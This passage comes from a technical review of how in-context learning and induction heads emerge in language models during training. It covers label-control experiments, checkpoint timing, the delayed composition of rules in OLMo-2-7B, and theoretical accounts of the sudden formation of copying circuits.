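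Random labels test how far a model can get without correct pairings. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, keep the reviews and the wording of the prompt but draw each example's label at random. They distinguish task recognition, which means identifying a task already known from training, from task learning, which means taking a new input-label mapping from the examples. A model that only recognises the task gives the same prediction whether it sees the pairs or just the reviews and the labels separately:

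p(y | new input, pairs) = p(y | new input, inputs, labels)

Such a model loses nothing when the pairings are wrong. Random draws can change how often each label appears, however, so a model that favours the most common label may answer differently. Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the existing labels instead, which keeps the counts the same. (They use the shuffled prompts to identify function-vector heads, not to measure accuracy.)

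Flipped labels make the examples contradict the prior the model learned in training. In the table, "positive" means the model followed the examples. "Negative" may mean that the model didn't use the pairings, or that it used them but gave more weight to its prior. In this prompt, repeating the last label also gives "negative", so experimenters need to vary the order and balance of the examples. Results with flipped and random labels appear later, with the evidence on learned priors.

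Replacing the labels with meaningless symbols removes the model's prior about labels without contradicting it. Pan and colleagues use numbers, letters or symbols as labels and remove any wording that describes the task. They found that models associate "0" with negative reviews, so they reassign the symbols to the classes for every prompt. Models also did better with numbers and letters than with signs such as "@", perhaps because numbers and letters are more common in training text, so a low score may partly reflect a poor choice of symbol. The model still relies on training to recognise a negative review, so the control tests only whether it can connect that knowledge to a new label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even this could be an advanced kind of task recognition.

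Doan and colleagues use "Foo" and "Bar" as labels in tasks such as deciding whether a string like "XHXH" follows a pattern. For each class, they report recall, the share of that class's cases the model labels correctly. When the classes are equal in size, a model that always answers "Foo" and one that guesses at random both have an overall accuracy of about 50%, but the first has a recall of 100% for "Foo" and 0% for "Bar", while the second has about 50% for each.

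Target-excluded evaluation, which leaves the correct label out of the examples, matters most when a task has few labels. With five examples, an ordinary prompt contains the correct label 97% of the time if there are two equally common labels, and 76% of the time if there are four. Excluding the target can also matter when a task has many possible answers but a few of them cover most cases. One of Şahin and colleagues' tasks, giving the second letter of a word as a capital, has 27 possible answers, but four of them cover 59.7% of the cases. When they excluded the target, their normally trained model's accuracy on this task dropped from 11.9% to 0.3%. Accuracy on translation did not change, because the answer to one question is hardly ever the answer to another.

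On film-review sentiment, the same model's accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%. The task has only two labels, so excluding the correct one gives all five examples the same wrong label, which strongly encourages the model to repeat it. The 2.7% shows how readily the model follows the labels in its prompt, but it is little evidence of what the model knows about sentiment or how well it could do with a balanced prompt.

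A model can also raise its score under target exclusion by avoiding tokens that are already in the prompt. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without rewarding copying scored 17.4% on sentiment with ordinary prompts and 36.8% with the correct label excluded, although one-sided examples ought to make the task harder. Avoidance would explain the rise, because an ordinary prompt usually contains both labels and the one-sided prompt contains only the wrong one. Some evidence from inside the model supports this explanation. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six reduced the likelihood of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the normally trained model. Avoidance can't fully explain the result, since the model still had to produce "negative" from an enormous vocabulary without seeing it in the prompt. One test would be to follow the same five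 "positive" examples with another favourable review, which a model that merely avoids repetition would also call negative.

### Checkpoint spacing

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely even a good probe can date an onset. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per model over a billion tokens: every million tokens from 1 million to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. They can date an onset in the first 10 million tokens to within 1 million, but one at 350 million only to within 100 million. Şahin and colleagues' checkpoints are about 210 million tokens apart throughout.

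Researchers studying public models can use only the checkpoints that the developers saved. Earlier studies put the onset of copying between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, depending on the model and how it was trained. Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only public family with checkpoints early enough to show the onset. The OLMo checkpoints begin at about 4 billion tokens, so a researcher who had only those would probably find induction heads in all of them, and couldn't tell whether the heads had formed suddenly or gradually, or whether they had formed before or after other changes in the model.

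Widely spaced snapshots can also make separate events look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model, about 50 million tokens apart, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, with the step count doubling each time. One snapshot of each large model came at 2.15 billion tokens. The next came at about 4.3 billion for most of them, and later for the largest two. Most of the early rise in copying and token-loss difference happened between these two snapshots. If copying had appeared a billion tokens before the other improvements, the curves could have looked the same. Olsson and colleagues counted this low resolution as a weakness of their evidence for large models.

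## In what order do the abilities appear in language models?

Language models first learn which tokens are common, then which tokens tend to follow which, and then how to copy. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise around when copying appears and keeps rising for the rest of training. The ability to combine several rules given in the prompt comes much later, and some models never acquire it.

| Ability | Models | When it appears |
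|---|---|---|
| Predicting common tokens | Pythia | within about 100 steps (200 million tokens) |
| Predicting common word pairs, then longer phrases | a transformer with 160 million parameters | within 4,000 steps (2 billion tokens) |
| Copying | models of Olsson and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
| Copying | Pythia | about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) |
| Few-shot accuracy starts to rise | Pythia | about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) |
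| Function-vector heads stand out | Pythia | about step 16,000 (over 30 billion tokens) |
| Following the request more than the nearest example | OLMo-2-7B | 336 to 630 billion tokens |
| Choosing the right combination of rules more often than chance | OLMo-2-7B | about 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Writing the right combination without being given options | OLMo-2-7B | about 3.6 trillion tokens |

No single model supplies all these dates, and the tests differ, so the order is more reliable than the gaps.

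### Before copying

At first, a model predicts common tokens regardless of context. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models' predictions during training with two rules, one that predicts tokens in proportion to their overall frequency and one that predicts whatever usually follows the current token. The predictions initially moved closer to both rules. They then moved away from the first while still approaching the second, and later moved away from the second too.

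Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression for phrases of up to five words. For more than 1,400 checkpoints, they compared the model's probabilities for words in real sentences with counts from the training data. The match with single-word frequency peaked first, then the match with word pairs, then with longer phrases. When frequency mattered most, a word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

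The pattern held in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It also held in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that are not transformers, which suggests that it comes from next-word prediction rather than attention.

The timing of each phase in one family of models doesn't transfer well to another. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step. Michaelov and colleagues studied models trained on a different dataset, OpenWebText, with about 0.5 million tokens per step. These models generally reached each phase in fewer steps, and so after far fewer tokens.

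### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, both small models with one to six layers and full language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1% to 2% of the way through training for a large model. The token-loss difference gained over 75% of its final value in the same window. Predictions had largely stopped improving after the first 50 tokens of a document before this window, but afterwards they kept improving further into the text.

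The training loss also had a visible bump, a short stretch in which it fell more steeply than just before. This is surprising because the loss is an average over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it. A visible change must affect a great many predictions. Among the small models, those with more than one layer had about the same loss as one-layer models until the bump, when their loss first became clearly lower.

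Olsson and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the change. Its timing did not match any scheduled change in training settings, such as the learning rate, and small models trained only on books went through it too. They also recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 individual tokens and reduced these losses to two dimensions. Each deeper model's path turned sharply during the same period of training, so its predictions were changing in kind as well as improving.

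One-layer models showed none of these changes. A standard one-layer model can't form an induction circuit, so this fits the theory that induction heads cause the rest. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The altered architecture described earlier, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key", is a better test because it makes induction heads easier to form without adding a layer. It blends each position's key, the vector that determines whether a head attends there, with the key before it:

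k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns separately for each head. The blend supplies the information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head.

The sharp rise in the token-loss difference appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones, as Olsson and colleagues expected if copying was the main cause. If copying were only one of several causes, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time.

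This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. It also counts against the idea that the jump requires a general ability to combine heads across layers, since a one-layer model cannot do that. But the experiment measured the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, and that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

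### Few-shot accuracy keeps rising

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy directly at eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they also averaged the scores of the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads. To compute a head's function-vector score, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, which makes the examples useless. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased.

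Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads emerged, at around step 1,000. Function-vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000, then rose gradually until the end of training.

Accuracy therefore rose for about 15,000 steps, or some 30 billion tokens, before function-vector heads stood out. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may have contributed to the early improvement and function-vector heads to the later part. This is plausible, but the function-vector score measures how much a head can restore the model's success at a task, so it stays low until the model has some success to restore. The heads may have begun contributing before the score could detect it. With only eight checkpoints, it's also hard to tell whether accuracy began to rise just before or just after copying emerged.

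The token-loss difference does not track the later improvement in few-shot scores. In the 3-billion-parameter models trained for *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the difference fell during training while few-shot scores rose. It fell because predictions near the 50th token improved more than predictions of later tokens.

Models also learn few-shot tasks in a fairly regular order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families on 91 simple tasks. The models first learned to repeat a word and to answer simple questions about whom or what a word refers to. They next learned to change a word to capitals, and then to make grammatical changes such as "run" to "running". Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and many multi-step tasks came last.

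Liu and colleagues ordered tasks by when a model first reached 80% accuracy on each. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The agreement was much weaker when they used a fraction of each model's own best score as the threshold. They suspect this is because a weak model can get close to its best score on a task while still doing poorly on it.

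Some of the tasks combined two others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three before both. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so they miss the first few billion tokens, when copying appears and few-shot accuracy starts to rise.

Models can also use a prompt to recognize what kind of sequence they are reading, in which case their loss should fall as the sequence goes on. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this in Pythia-12B with artificial sequences that matched the training data only in how often single tokens appear, or only in how often pairs of tokens appear. Loss was already falling over the course of the single-token sequences by training step 1,000. It fell over the course of the pair sequences only after step 8,000,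 or about 16 billion tokens, well after copying normally appears in Pythia.

### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Many of the heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of specialized induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head showed the reverse shift.

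One possible explanation is that a head that can find and copy a relevant earlier token is a good starting point for one that summarizes a task, and training then replaces the simpler mechanism with the more useful one. This would explain why induction heads become function-vector heads but not the reverse. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a head doesn't have to copy first.

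Yin and Steinhardt also considered whether these heads serve as both induction heads and function-vector heads. A head's induction score could fall because its attention is now divided between several tasks, even if it can still copy. But disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowers few-shot accuracy considerably, so the function-vector role doesn't seem to depend on copying.

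The reuse could even be due only to where the heads are in the network. Induction heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and function-vector heads are slightly later, so heads in this region may simply be well placed for both functions. In that case, function-vector heads might have formed without any copying. Şahin and colleagues later tested whether few-shot ability needs copying by suppressing copying during training.

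### What happens when a model grows or loops its layers

The way a model gets its layers can change the history of its copying heads. For *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, researchers trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter design on the same 100 billion tokens:

- The standard model had 36 layers throughout.
- The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it had 36. After each duplication, the copies trained independently.
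- The looped model ran one block of eight layers twice, so it applied 36 layers but had only 28 different ones.

The early duplications briefly lowered the grown model's prefix-matching scores, but those scores finished above the standard model's. The looped model's scores finished close to the standard model's.

The researchers then traced the grown model's twelve highest-scoring heads back through the duplications. All twelve descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten came from two heads that already had high scores before the first duplication, after about 6.5 billion tokens. Growing the model had therefore mostly duplicated copying heads that formed early.

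Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads, which supports the order that Yin and Steinhardt found in Pythia. The function-vector heads were also less concentrated, with the grown model's top twelve descending from eight original heads. However, this experiment included only one training run of each version, and its checkpoints were nearly 5 billion tokens apart, too far to show exactly when copying began.

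### Combining rules from the prompt

In many few-shot tasks, a model can do well by reusing an earlier answer. *From Copying to Composition* uses a made-up-word task in which this strategy fails. A shortened prompt might look like this:

```
small vek = vek-an
big dolm = dolm-ot
one tri = tri-es
many obb = obb-ul
small one lup = lup-an-es
small many sark = sark-an-ul
big one fenn = fenn-ot-es
big many gorp =
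```

The rules add "ot" for "big" and "ul" for "many", so the answer is "gorp-ot-ul". No earlier line combines these endings. A model that copies the endings from the closest example, "big one fenn", will write "gorp-ot-es". Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

When the probabilities of the copied and correct answers were compared in 17 finished models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave the correct answer at least that much, and three fell in between. Model size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the rules.

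The researchers also wanted to know which part of the prompt controlled the choice. Let m be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the copied answer. They prevented the answer position from attending to the ending in the closest example ("es" here) and recorded how far m moved. They then did the same with the word naming the requested value ("many"), and compared the two effects:

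D = |change in m with the closest ending blocked| − |change in m with the requested value blocked|

The closest example affects the answer more than the request does when D is positive, and less when D is negative. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, blocking the closest ending moved m from −2.1 to +2.6, making the correct answer the more likely one.

### A long delay in OLMo-2-7B

OLMo-2-7B learned the parts of this task well before it could combine them. It could repeat the new word by about 11 billion training tokens and write combinations already shown in the prompt by about 224 billion. It could apply a single ending rule by 76 billion tokens for the first property and 338 billion for the second.

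Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the request overtook the closest example as the main influence. At 630 billion, the model chose the correct answer from the four possible combinations less often than the 25% expected by chance. It passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. Writing the correct word without being given options took until about 3.6 trillion tokens, when the model did so on only 15% of prompts.

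A model that consistently prefers one wrong answer scores below chance, so accuracy stayed low for hundreds of billions of tokens while the model's use of the prompt was changing.

The researchers followed 16 other training runs, six of which also ended above chance:

| Run | Did control shift before accuracy rose? |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | yes, on every criterion |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | yes, on every criterion |
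| OLMo-2-13B | yes, but the shift briefly reversed |
| SmolLM3-3B | yes, but the closest example later regained influence |
| Marin-8B | unknown, because both changes came before the first public checkpoint |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | not clearly: control wavered until after accuracy had passed chance |

Two runs therefore agree fully, and two with reservations. Of the two that agree fully, only Comma comes from another developer, since OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-2-7B come from the same laboratory.

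None of the ten runs that stayed below chance showed a lasting shift in control. The Pythia models among them stopped at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2-7B shifted, so they may not have trained long enough. But OLMoE, from the OLMo family, trained on 5 trillion tokens without shifting, so more training is evidently not always enough.

The timing also depends heavily on how the prompt presents the task. When the researchers used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, a tenth of the original figure. Control shifted at about the same time, so the long delay disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, and both changes happened within about 20 steps.

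### Does copying have to fade first?

Combining appears late, and copying interferes with it to some extent. To weaken copying in Pythia-2.8B, the researchers replaced the outputs of its 16 strongest induction heads with outputs from other prompts. When they supplied the correct start of the answer, the model's accuracy on the next ending rose from 18% to 49%. When the model had to write the whole word itself, its success rate rose only from 5% to 11%.

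Training against copying had a similar result. The researchers continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer. Those heads almost stopped attending to the closest ending, but the model still never wrote the correct word. Copying also does not have to disappear before a model can combine rules. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the main copy-favouring heads had as large an effect at about 1 trillion tokens, after control had shifted, as at 168 billion.

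The researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary text, with 3% of it replaced by synthetic practice documents that define endings and then give exercises in combining them. After 50 million tokens, the model wrote the correct word on 56% of test prompts, up from almost none. Training on a billion tokens that included natural passages defining a term and later using it had no such effect. The long delay in OLMo-2-7B may therefore occur more because the skill rarely helps predict ordinary text than because it is hard to learn.

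The fine-tuning data also determined which ability improved. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that each contain a definition of a label, term or rule, followed by a question that depends on it. This raised the model's accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on the original documents, but did not improve its performance on the word-ending task.

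## Why does the copying circuit form suddenly?

An induction circuit has several parts, and each is nearly useless without the others. A record of the previous token doesn't lower the loss unless a later head reads it, and that head can't match the current token against records that no earlier head has written. Finding the right position doesn't help if the head fails to raise the logit of the token there. Training strengthens a part only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss, so at first every part improves very slowly. But each improvement makes the other parts more useful, so they begin to improve faster.

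An invented example shows how abrupt this can be. Give the three parts (the record, the match and the output) strengths between 0 and 1, and let the strength of the whole circuit be their product. The benefit of improving one part then depends on the product of the other two. If all three have the same strength x, each grows at the rate

dx/dt = x²

Starting from 0.1, the solution is x = 1/(10 − t):

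| Time | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each part (x) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strength of the circuit (x³) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 1 |

For the first five units of time the circuit stays below 1% of its full strength. In the last unit it goes from an eighth to the whole. Nothing outside the circuit changes at time 8. (The equation leaves out the slowdown as the remaining error shrinks, so it only makes sense up to x = 1.)

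If one part were complete from the start, the other two would grow as dx/dt = x and finish at time 2.3. If two were complete, the last would grow at a constant rate, with no slow start, and finish at time 0.9. So one could test this explanation by giving a model some of the parts and seeing whether it still learns the rest suddenly.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran this test on a transformer with two attention-only layers of eight heads each. The model was so small that ordinary training took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters with a label after each, then one of the characters again. In the prompt "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0. The labels came at random from a set of five and changed with every prompt, so the model could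 not store them in its weights.

Accuracy first plateaued at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, but not how to tell which was right. Then the loss dropped abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on characters and label pairs it had not seen in training.

Singh and colleagues then trained new models with parts of the circuit clamped. From the first training step, they replaced chosen internal values with those a perfect circuit would produce, and let training adjust everything else. For example, they forced a first-layer head to put all its attention on the preceding token. Copying weights from a finished model would not have worked as well, because each training run stores the record in different dimensions of the running vector, and a second layer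 with different starting weights takes much longer to learn to read it.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Writing the record, matching, copying | Almost the same as with nothing supplied |
| The whole first layer | Matching, copying | A sharper drop, under half as long |
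| Copying | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
| First layer, copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer, matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The results resemble the invented example. The model still learned suddenly when two or more parts were missing, but it learned gradually when only copying was missing. Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and its copying. Earlier work had focused on the first two and mostly assumed that copying was easy.

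The data determined which subcircuit delayed the others. Adding more kinds of character made the model learn matching more slowly but did not affect copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but did not affect matching. Either change delayed the sudden drop in the complete model's loss. Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not train language models to test this.

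To find out how fast a model can learn one part, the experimenter has to supply the others throughout training. Singh and colleagues also tried supplying them only afterward, by taking each checkpoint from ordinary training, filling in the missing parts perfectly, and measuring the loss. The resulting curves still dropped suddenly, even for copying, because copying had been growing slowly while the other parts were weak.

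Having more heads also made the model learn faster, although it did not need them all once trained. Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the other seven disabled, but the loss dropped later than in the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full model, and it ended up the strongest. Disabling it after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads could perform the same function.

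### Simpler predictions come first

Before the sudden drop, the model in this experiment had already found the fairly good strategy of picking one of the two labels in the prompt. Other small transformers also reach a simpler solution before they learn to copy, and that solution can hinder copying.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two or three symbols. Each sequence was a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the symbols it had seen so far. Take the sequence "a b a b a b a b a":

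| Strategy | Probability that "b" comes next |
|---|---|
| Treat all symbols as equally likely | 50% |
| Count single symbols | about 44% (4 of 9) |
| Count what has followed "a" | 83% |

The last figure comes from the formula (c + 1)/(n + k), where c is the number of times "b" has followed "a" (4), n is the number of times anything has followed "a" (also 4), and k is the number of symbols (2). The 1 is added because every set of probabilities is equally likely before the sequence starts.

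The models went through these strategies in order. The loss dropped quickly to the level of single-symbol counts, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped abruptly to almost the best possible value. By then the first layer was attending to the previous symbol, and the second layer to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This is an induction circuit that averages over all earlier matches instead of copying just one. In one-layer models, the second drop never happened.

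Learning to count single symbols seems to delay learning to count pairs rather than help it. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-symbol counts carried no information, the models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau. This held even when the models were tested on the original kind of chain.

An analysis of a simplified model with the same two ingredients explains the order in which the layers learn. The first training update moves the second layer towards correct matching, but moves the first layer the wrong way, towards the current symbol instead of the previous one. Since the second layer has hardly changed at this point, the model effectively counts single symbols. The first layer gets a useful signal only after the second layer is partly right.

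The analysis also predicted a pattern that Edelman and colleagues then found in real transformers. Shortly before the drop, the first layer starts to give more weight to symbols an odd number of places back, such as three or five, although only the symbol immediately before is useful. The simplified model explains less about the length of the plateau, because it spent little or no time relying on counts of single symbols.

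These chains had no fixed pairs to store, because every sequence had new probabilities. Real text contains both global pairs and pairs specific to one sequence. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", while a made-up surname follows a first name only in one story. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) imitated this mixture in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated text from the character-pair frequencies in Shakespeare, except that in each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by one character chosen for that sequence. The model learned the global pairs quickly and the sequence-specific ones later, with an induction circuit.

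Bietti and colleagues also froze different parts of the model for the first 300 training steps. The attention weights learned nothing useful until the model had learned the output matrix, which turns what the induction head reads into a prediction, but the output matrix could learn without them. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the head reads an average of the whole sequence. That average predicts poorly, but it always contains the right character if the trigger has appeared before. Over many sequences, the output matrix can therefore learn to raise the logits of whatever the head reads. The matching attention learns next and the previous-token attention last, so the circuit forms backwards from the output.

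Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculated how long the plateau lasts in a model simple enough to solve. The model had to do two things at once: output the token two places before the last one, and do what an induction head does. The first job stands in for a stored pattern of four tokens, because it follows a fixed rule about the most recent text. The model learned the fixed rule almost immediately. It made little progress on copying for a long time, and then learned it suddenly. The length of the plateau is proportional to

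(1 + r)² · L · ln(1/s) / w²

where r is the weight of the fixed rule in the task relative to copying, L is the length of the sequence, s is the size of the model's weights at the start, and w is how sharply the head has to match. If r goes from 1 to 3, the plateau becomes four times as long. If s goes from 0.01 to 0.0001, it doubles.

The starting size matters because the query and key weights multiply each other. Each grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so the match grows exponentially, but from such a tiny value that it seems to make no progress for a long time. The weight that controls the fixed rule, which depends only on position, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its own size. Sequence length and relative weight matter because they determine how much of the loss comes from copying.

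Wang and colleagues made the problem solvable by training the first layer to completion before the second, the reverse of the order Bietti and colleagues observed. Their plateau therefore doesn't include a wait for a previous-token head. Their result shows that the match alone can cause a sudden rise, which agrees with the sharp drop Singh and colleagues saw after they supplied the whole first layer.

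### Three numbers that describe the circuit

Training all the parts together is harder to analyse. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) does so for a minimal task. The prompt lists N items, each with a label, then repeats one of the items, and the model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so there is nothing to memorise.

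Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer with 28D² weights, where D is the length of each vector, so D = 64 would give 114,688 weights. They proved that training moves the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the size of D or N.

The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way gives another set that was just as likely to appear. Because both sets are equally likely, the average training update can't contain anything that depends on particular vectors. Training can only adjust how strongly the model applies each of a few general operations, such as "compare an item with itself" or "look one position back". The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update averages over all possible data. Muşat and colleagues also trained the model in the usual way, on random batches, and the final weights had the predicted structure.

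Only three of the 19 numbers ended up large:

- **α** makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- **β** makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it.
- **γ** outputs the label that the second layer has found.

These are the same three jobs that Singh and colleagues separated by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues let training change only these three numbers, the loss fell in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 directions were not helping. Reddy had already used three such parameters in a 2023 model of classification, discussed later, but put them in by hand.

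In this reduced model, γ always grows first, then β, then α. The reasons also explain why long prompts delay the circuit:

1. At the start, both layers attend evenly to everything, so the second layer reads an average of the whole prompt. The correct label is in that average, but its share is only about 1/N. This gives γ a weak signal, and the time it needs grows in proportion to N.
2. Once γ is in place, better matching would lower the loss. The first layer still averages everything up to each position, so each label carries only a faint record of its own item. That record is fainter still at later positions, and absent at earlier ones, so the right label does match best. But the record has a strength of about 1/N, and shifting the second layer's attention towards one position among many changes its output by only about 1/N. The two effects multiply, so β needs time proportional to N².
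3. With β and γ in place, a clearer record helps a great deal, and α grows quickly.

The whole circuit therefore takes time proportional to N² to form. For long prompts, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the model takes to learn to copy. The plateau that Wang and colleagues calculated grows only in proportion to length, probably because their first layer was already finished, which leaves one weak signal instead of two.

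The parts of the circuit develop at different times, so the invented example at the start of this section, where they grow together, is wrong on this point. Even an untrained layer passes on a little of the right information, which lets the output develop before the attention does. Progress still speeds up late, because the last part to form has the strongest signal.

The N² result requires more assumptions than the result about the 19 directions. It applies only when the three numbers are all that can change, all the vectors are at right angles, and the final item always comes from the last pair. It also concerns the number of pairs in an artificial prompt. Researchers have fitted a separate timing law for language models, which the next section covers.

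### Competing circuits

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to deeper models and a wider range of tasks, including ones where the model can store some of the answers. It uses these additional settings to study how one solution interferes with another.

In a two-layer model, storing the usual partner of each token takes only one of these numbers, whereas copying takes three. The model therefore learns the stored pairs first, and they then take away most of the reason to learn copying. Let r be the share of predictions about rare tokens, which never recur often enough for the model to store a partner. Let v be the share of common tokens that have an unusual partner in the current prompt. Once the model has stored the usual pairs, the training signal for copying shrinks to a fraction

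r + (1 − r) · v

of what it would otherwise be. If r and v are both 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so copying gets less than a fifth of its former signal. The rest of the predictions are already right. This gives a precise reason for the delay that Bietti and colleagues saw, although the formula is exact only when the model has stored the pairs very firmly and the vocabulary is large.

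Copying circuits can also hinder each other's formation. A three-layer model with one head per layer can form an induction circuit in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and any of these can solve the task. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two of the matching weights and found that these values determined which circuit the model ended up with. For some starting values, a tiny change was enough to produce a different circuit.

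The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its own matching weight started large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large starting values for both its own matching weight and the one in layers 2 and 3, so which circuit formed did not depend simply on which had the largest starting weights.

Musat and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 can share a previous-token head, so they don't interfere much. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the later layers for different jobs and inhibits both. If it starts strongly, it may therefore suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which leaves room for the one in layers 1 and 2. The histories of 12 training runs seemed to support this. If larger models behave the same way, induction heads could form in different places in two runs on identical data solely because the random starting weights differed.

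### More data instead of more training

The explanations so far cover changes over training time, but an ability can also appear suddenly as the amount of training data increases, even if every model trains until it stops improving. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied this for the previous-token head by training a network with one attention layer to output the previous token at each position of a random sequence.

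In this task, the network can attend equally to all positions, which tells it only which tokens are common in the sequence, or it can attend to the previous token, which gives the exact answer. The second pattern fits the data better, but it requires larger and more specific weights, which are less probable before training. Lavie and colleagues calculated which pattern is the most probable overall for a given number of training sequences. With few sequences, it is the uniform pattern, because its weights are smaller. With enough sequences, the better fit of the previous-token pattern outweighs this advantage.

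The change in between depends on how the head turns scores into attention. Ordinary transformers use softmax, the exponential formula given earlier. With softmax, the best solution jumped from near-uniform attention to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped at the same point. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Boiling is a familiar example. Water and steam are both possible states, and the more stable one switches from water to steam at the boiling point, so the density jumps instead of changing gradually.

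Linear attention, a simplified version without the exponential, changed in stages. With 20 sequences, the attention layer contributed nothing. By 100, it was attending to all positions equally. It got there by a second-order transition, in which a quantity starts to grow at a definite point but grows continuously from zero. A magnet behaves like this when it cools: below a critical temperature its magnetism appears, weak at first and then stronger. After that, the linear network shifted gradually towards the previous token, with a visible pattern at about 300 sequences and a sharp one at 800. No single point marks this last change. (Softmax skips the first stage because its weights must add up to 1, so an untrained head already attends to everything about equally.)

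Networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, closely matched the calculations. For linear attention, the comparison excludes runs that got stuck and did not reach the best solution. With softmax attention, every run reached it.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that nothing in a network's behaviour signals that a first-order transition is near, whereas a second-order transition comes after growing fluctuations that an observer could monitor. This is right about watching a single network, but their theory also lets someone who knows the task and the architecture estimate how many training sequences the jump requires. For long sequences of length L, that number grows roughly as L · (ln L)².

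It is less clear how much this jump contributes to the sudden formation of the full circuit. Lavie and colleagues train their network directly to find the previous token, whereas in next-token training, a previous-token head lowers the loss mainly once a later head uses its output. And when Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token attention pattern from the start, the loss curve hardly changed, so at least in their task, the circuit would form suddenly even if it didn't have to learn this pattern.

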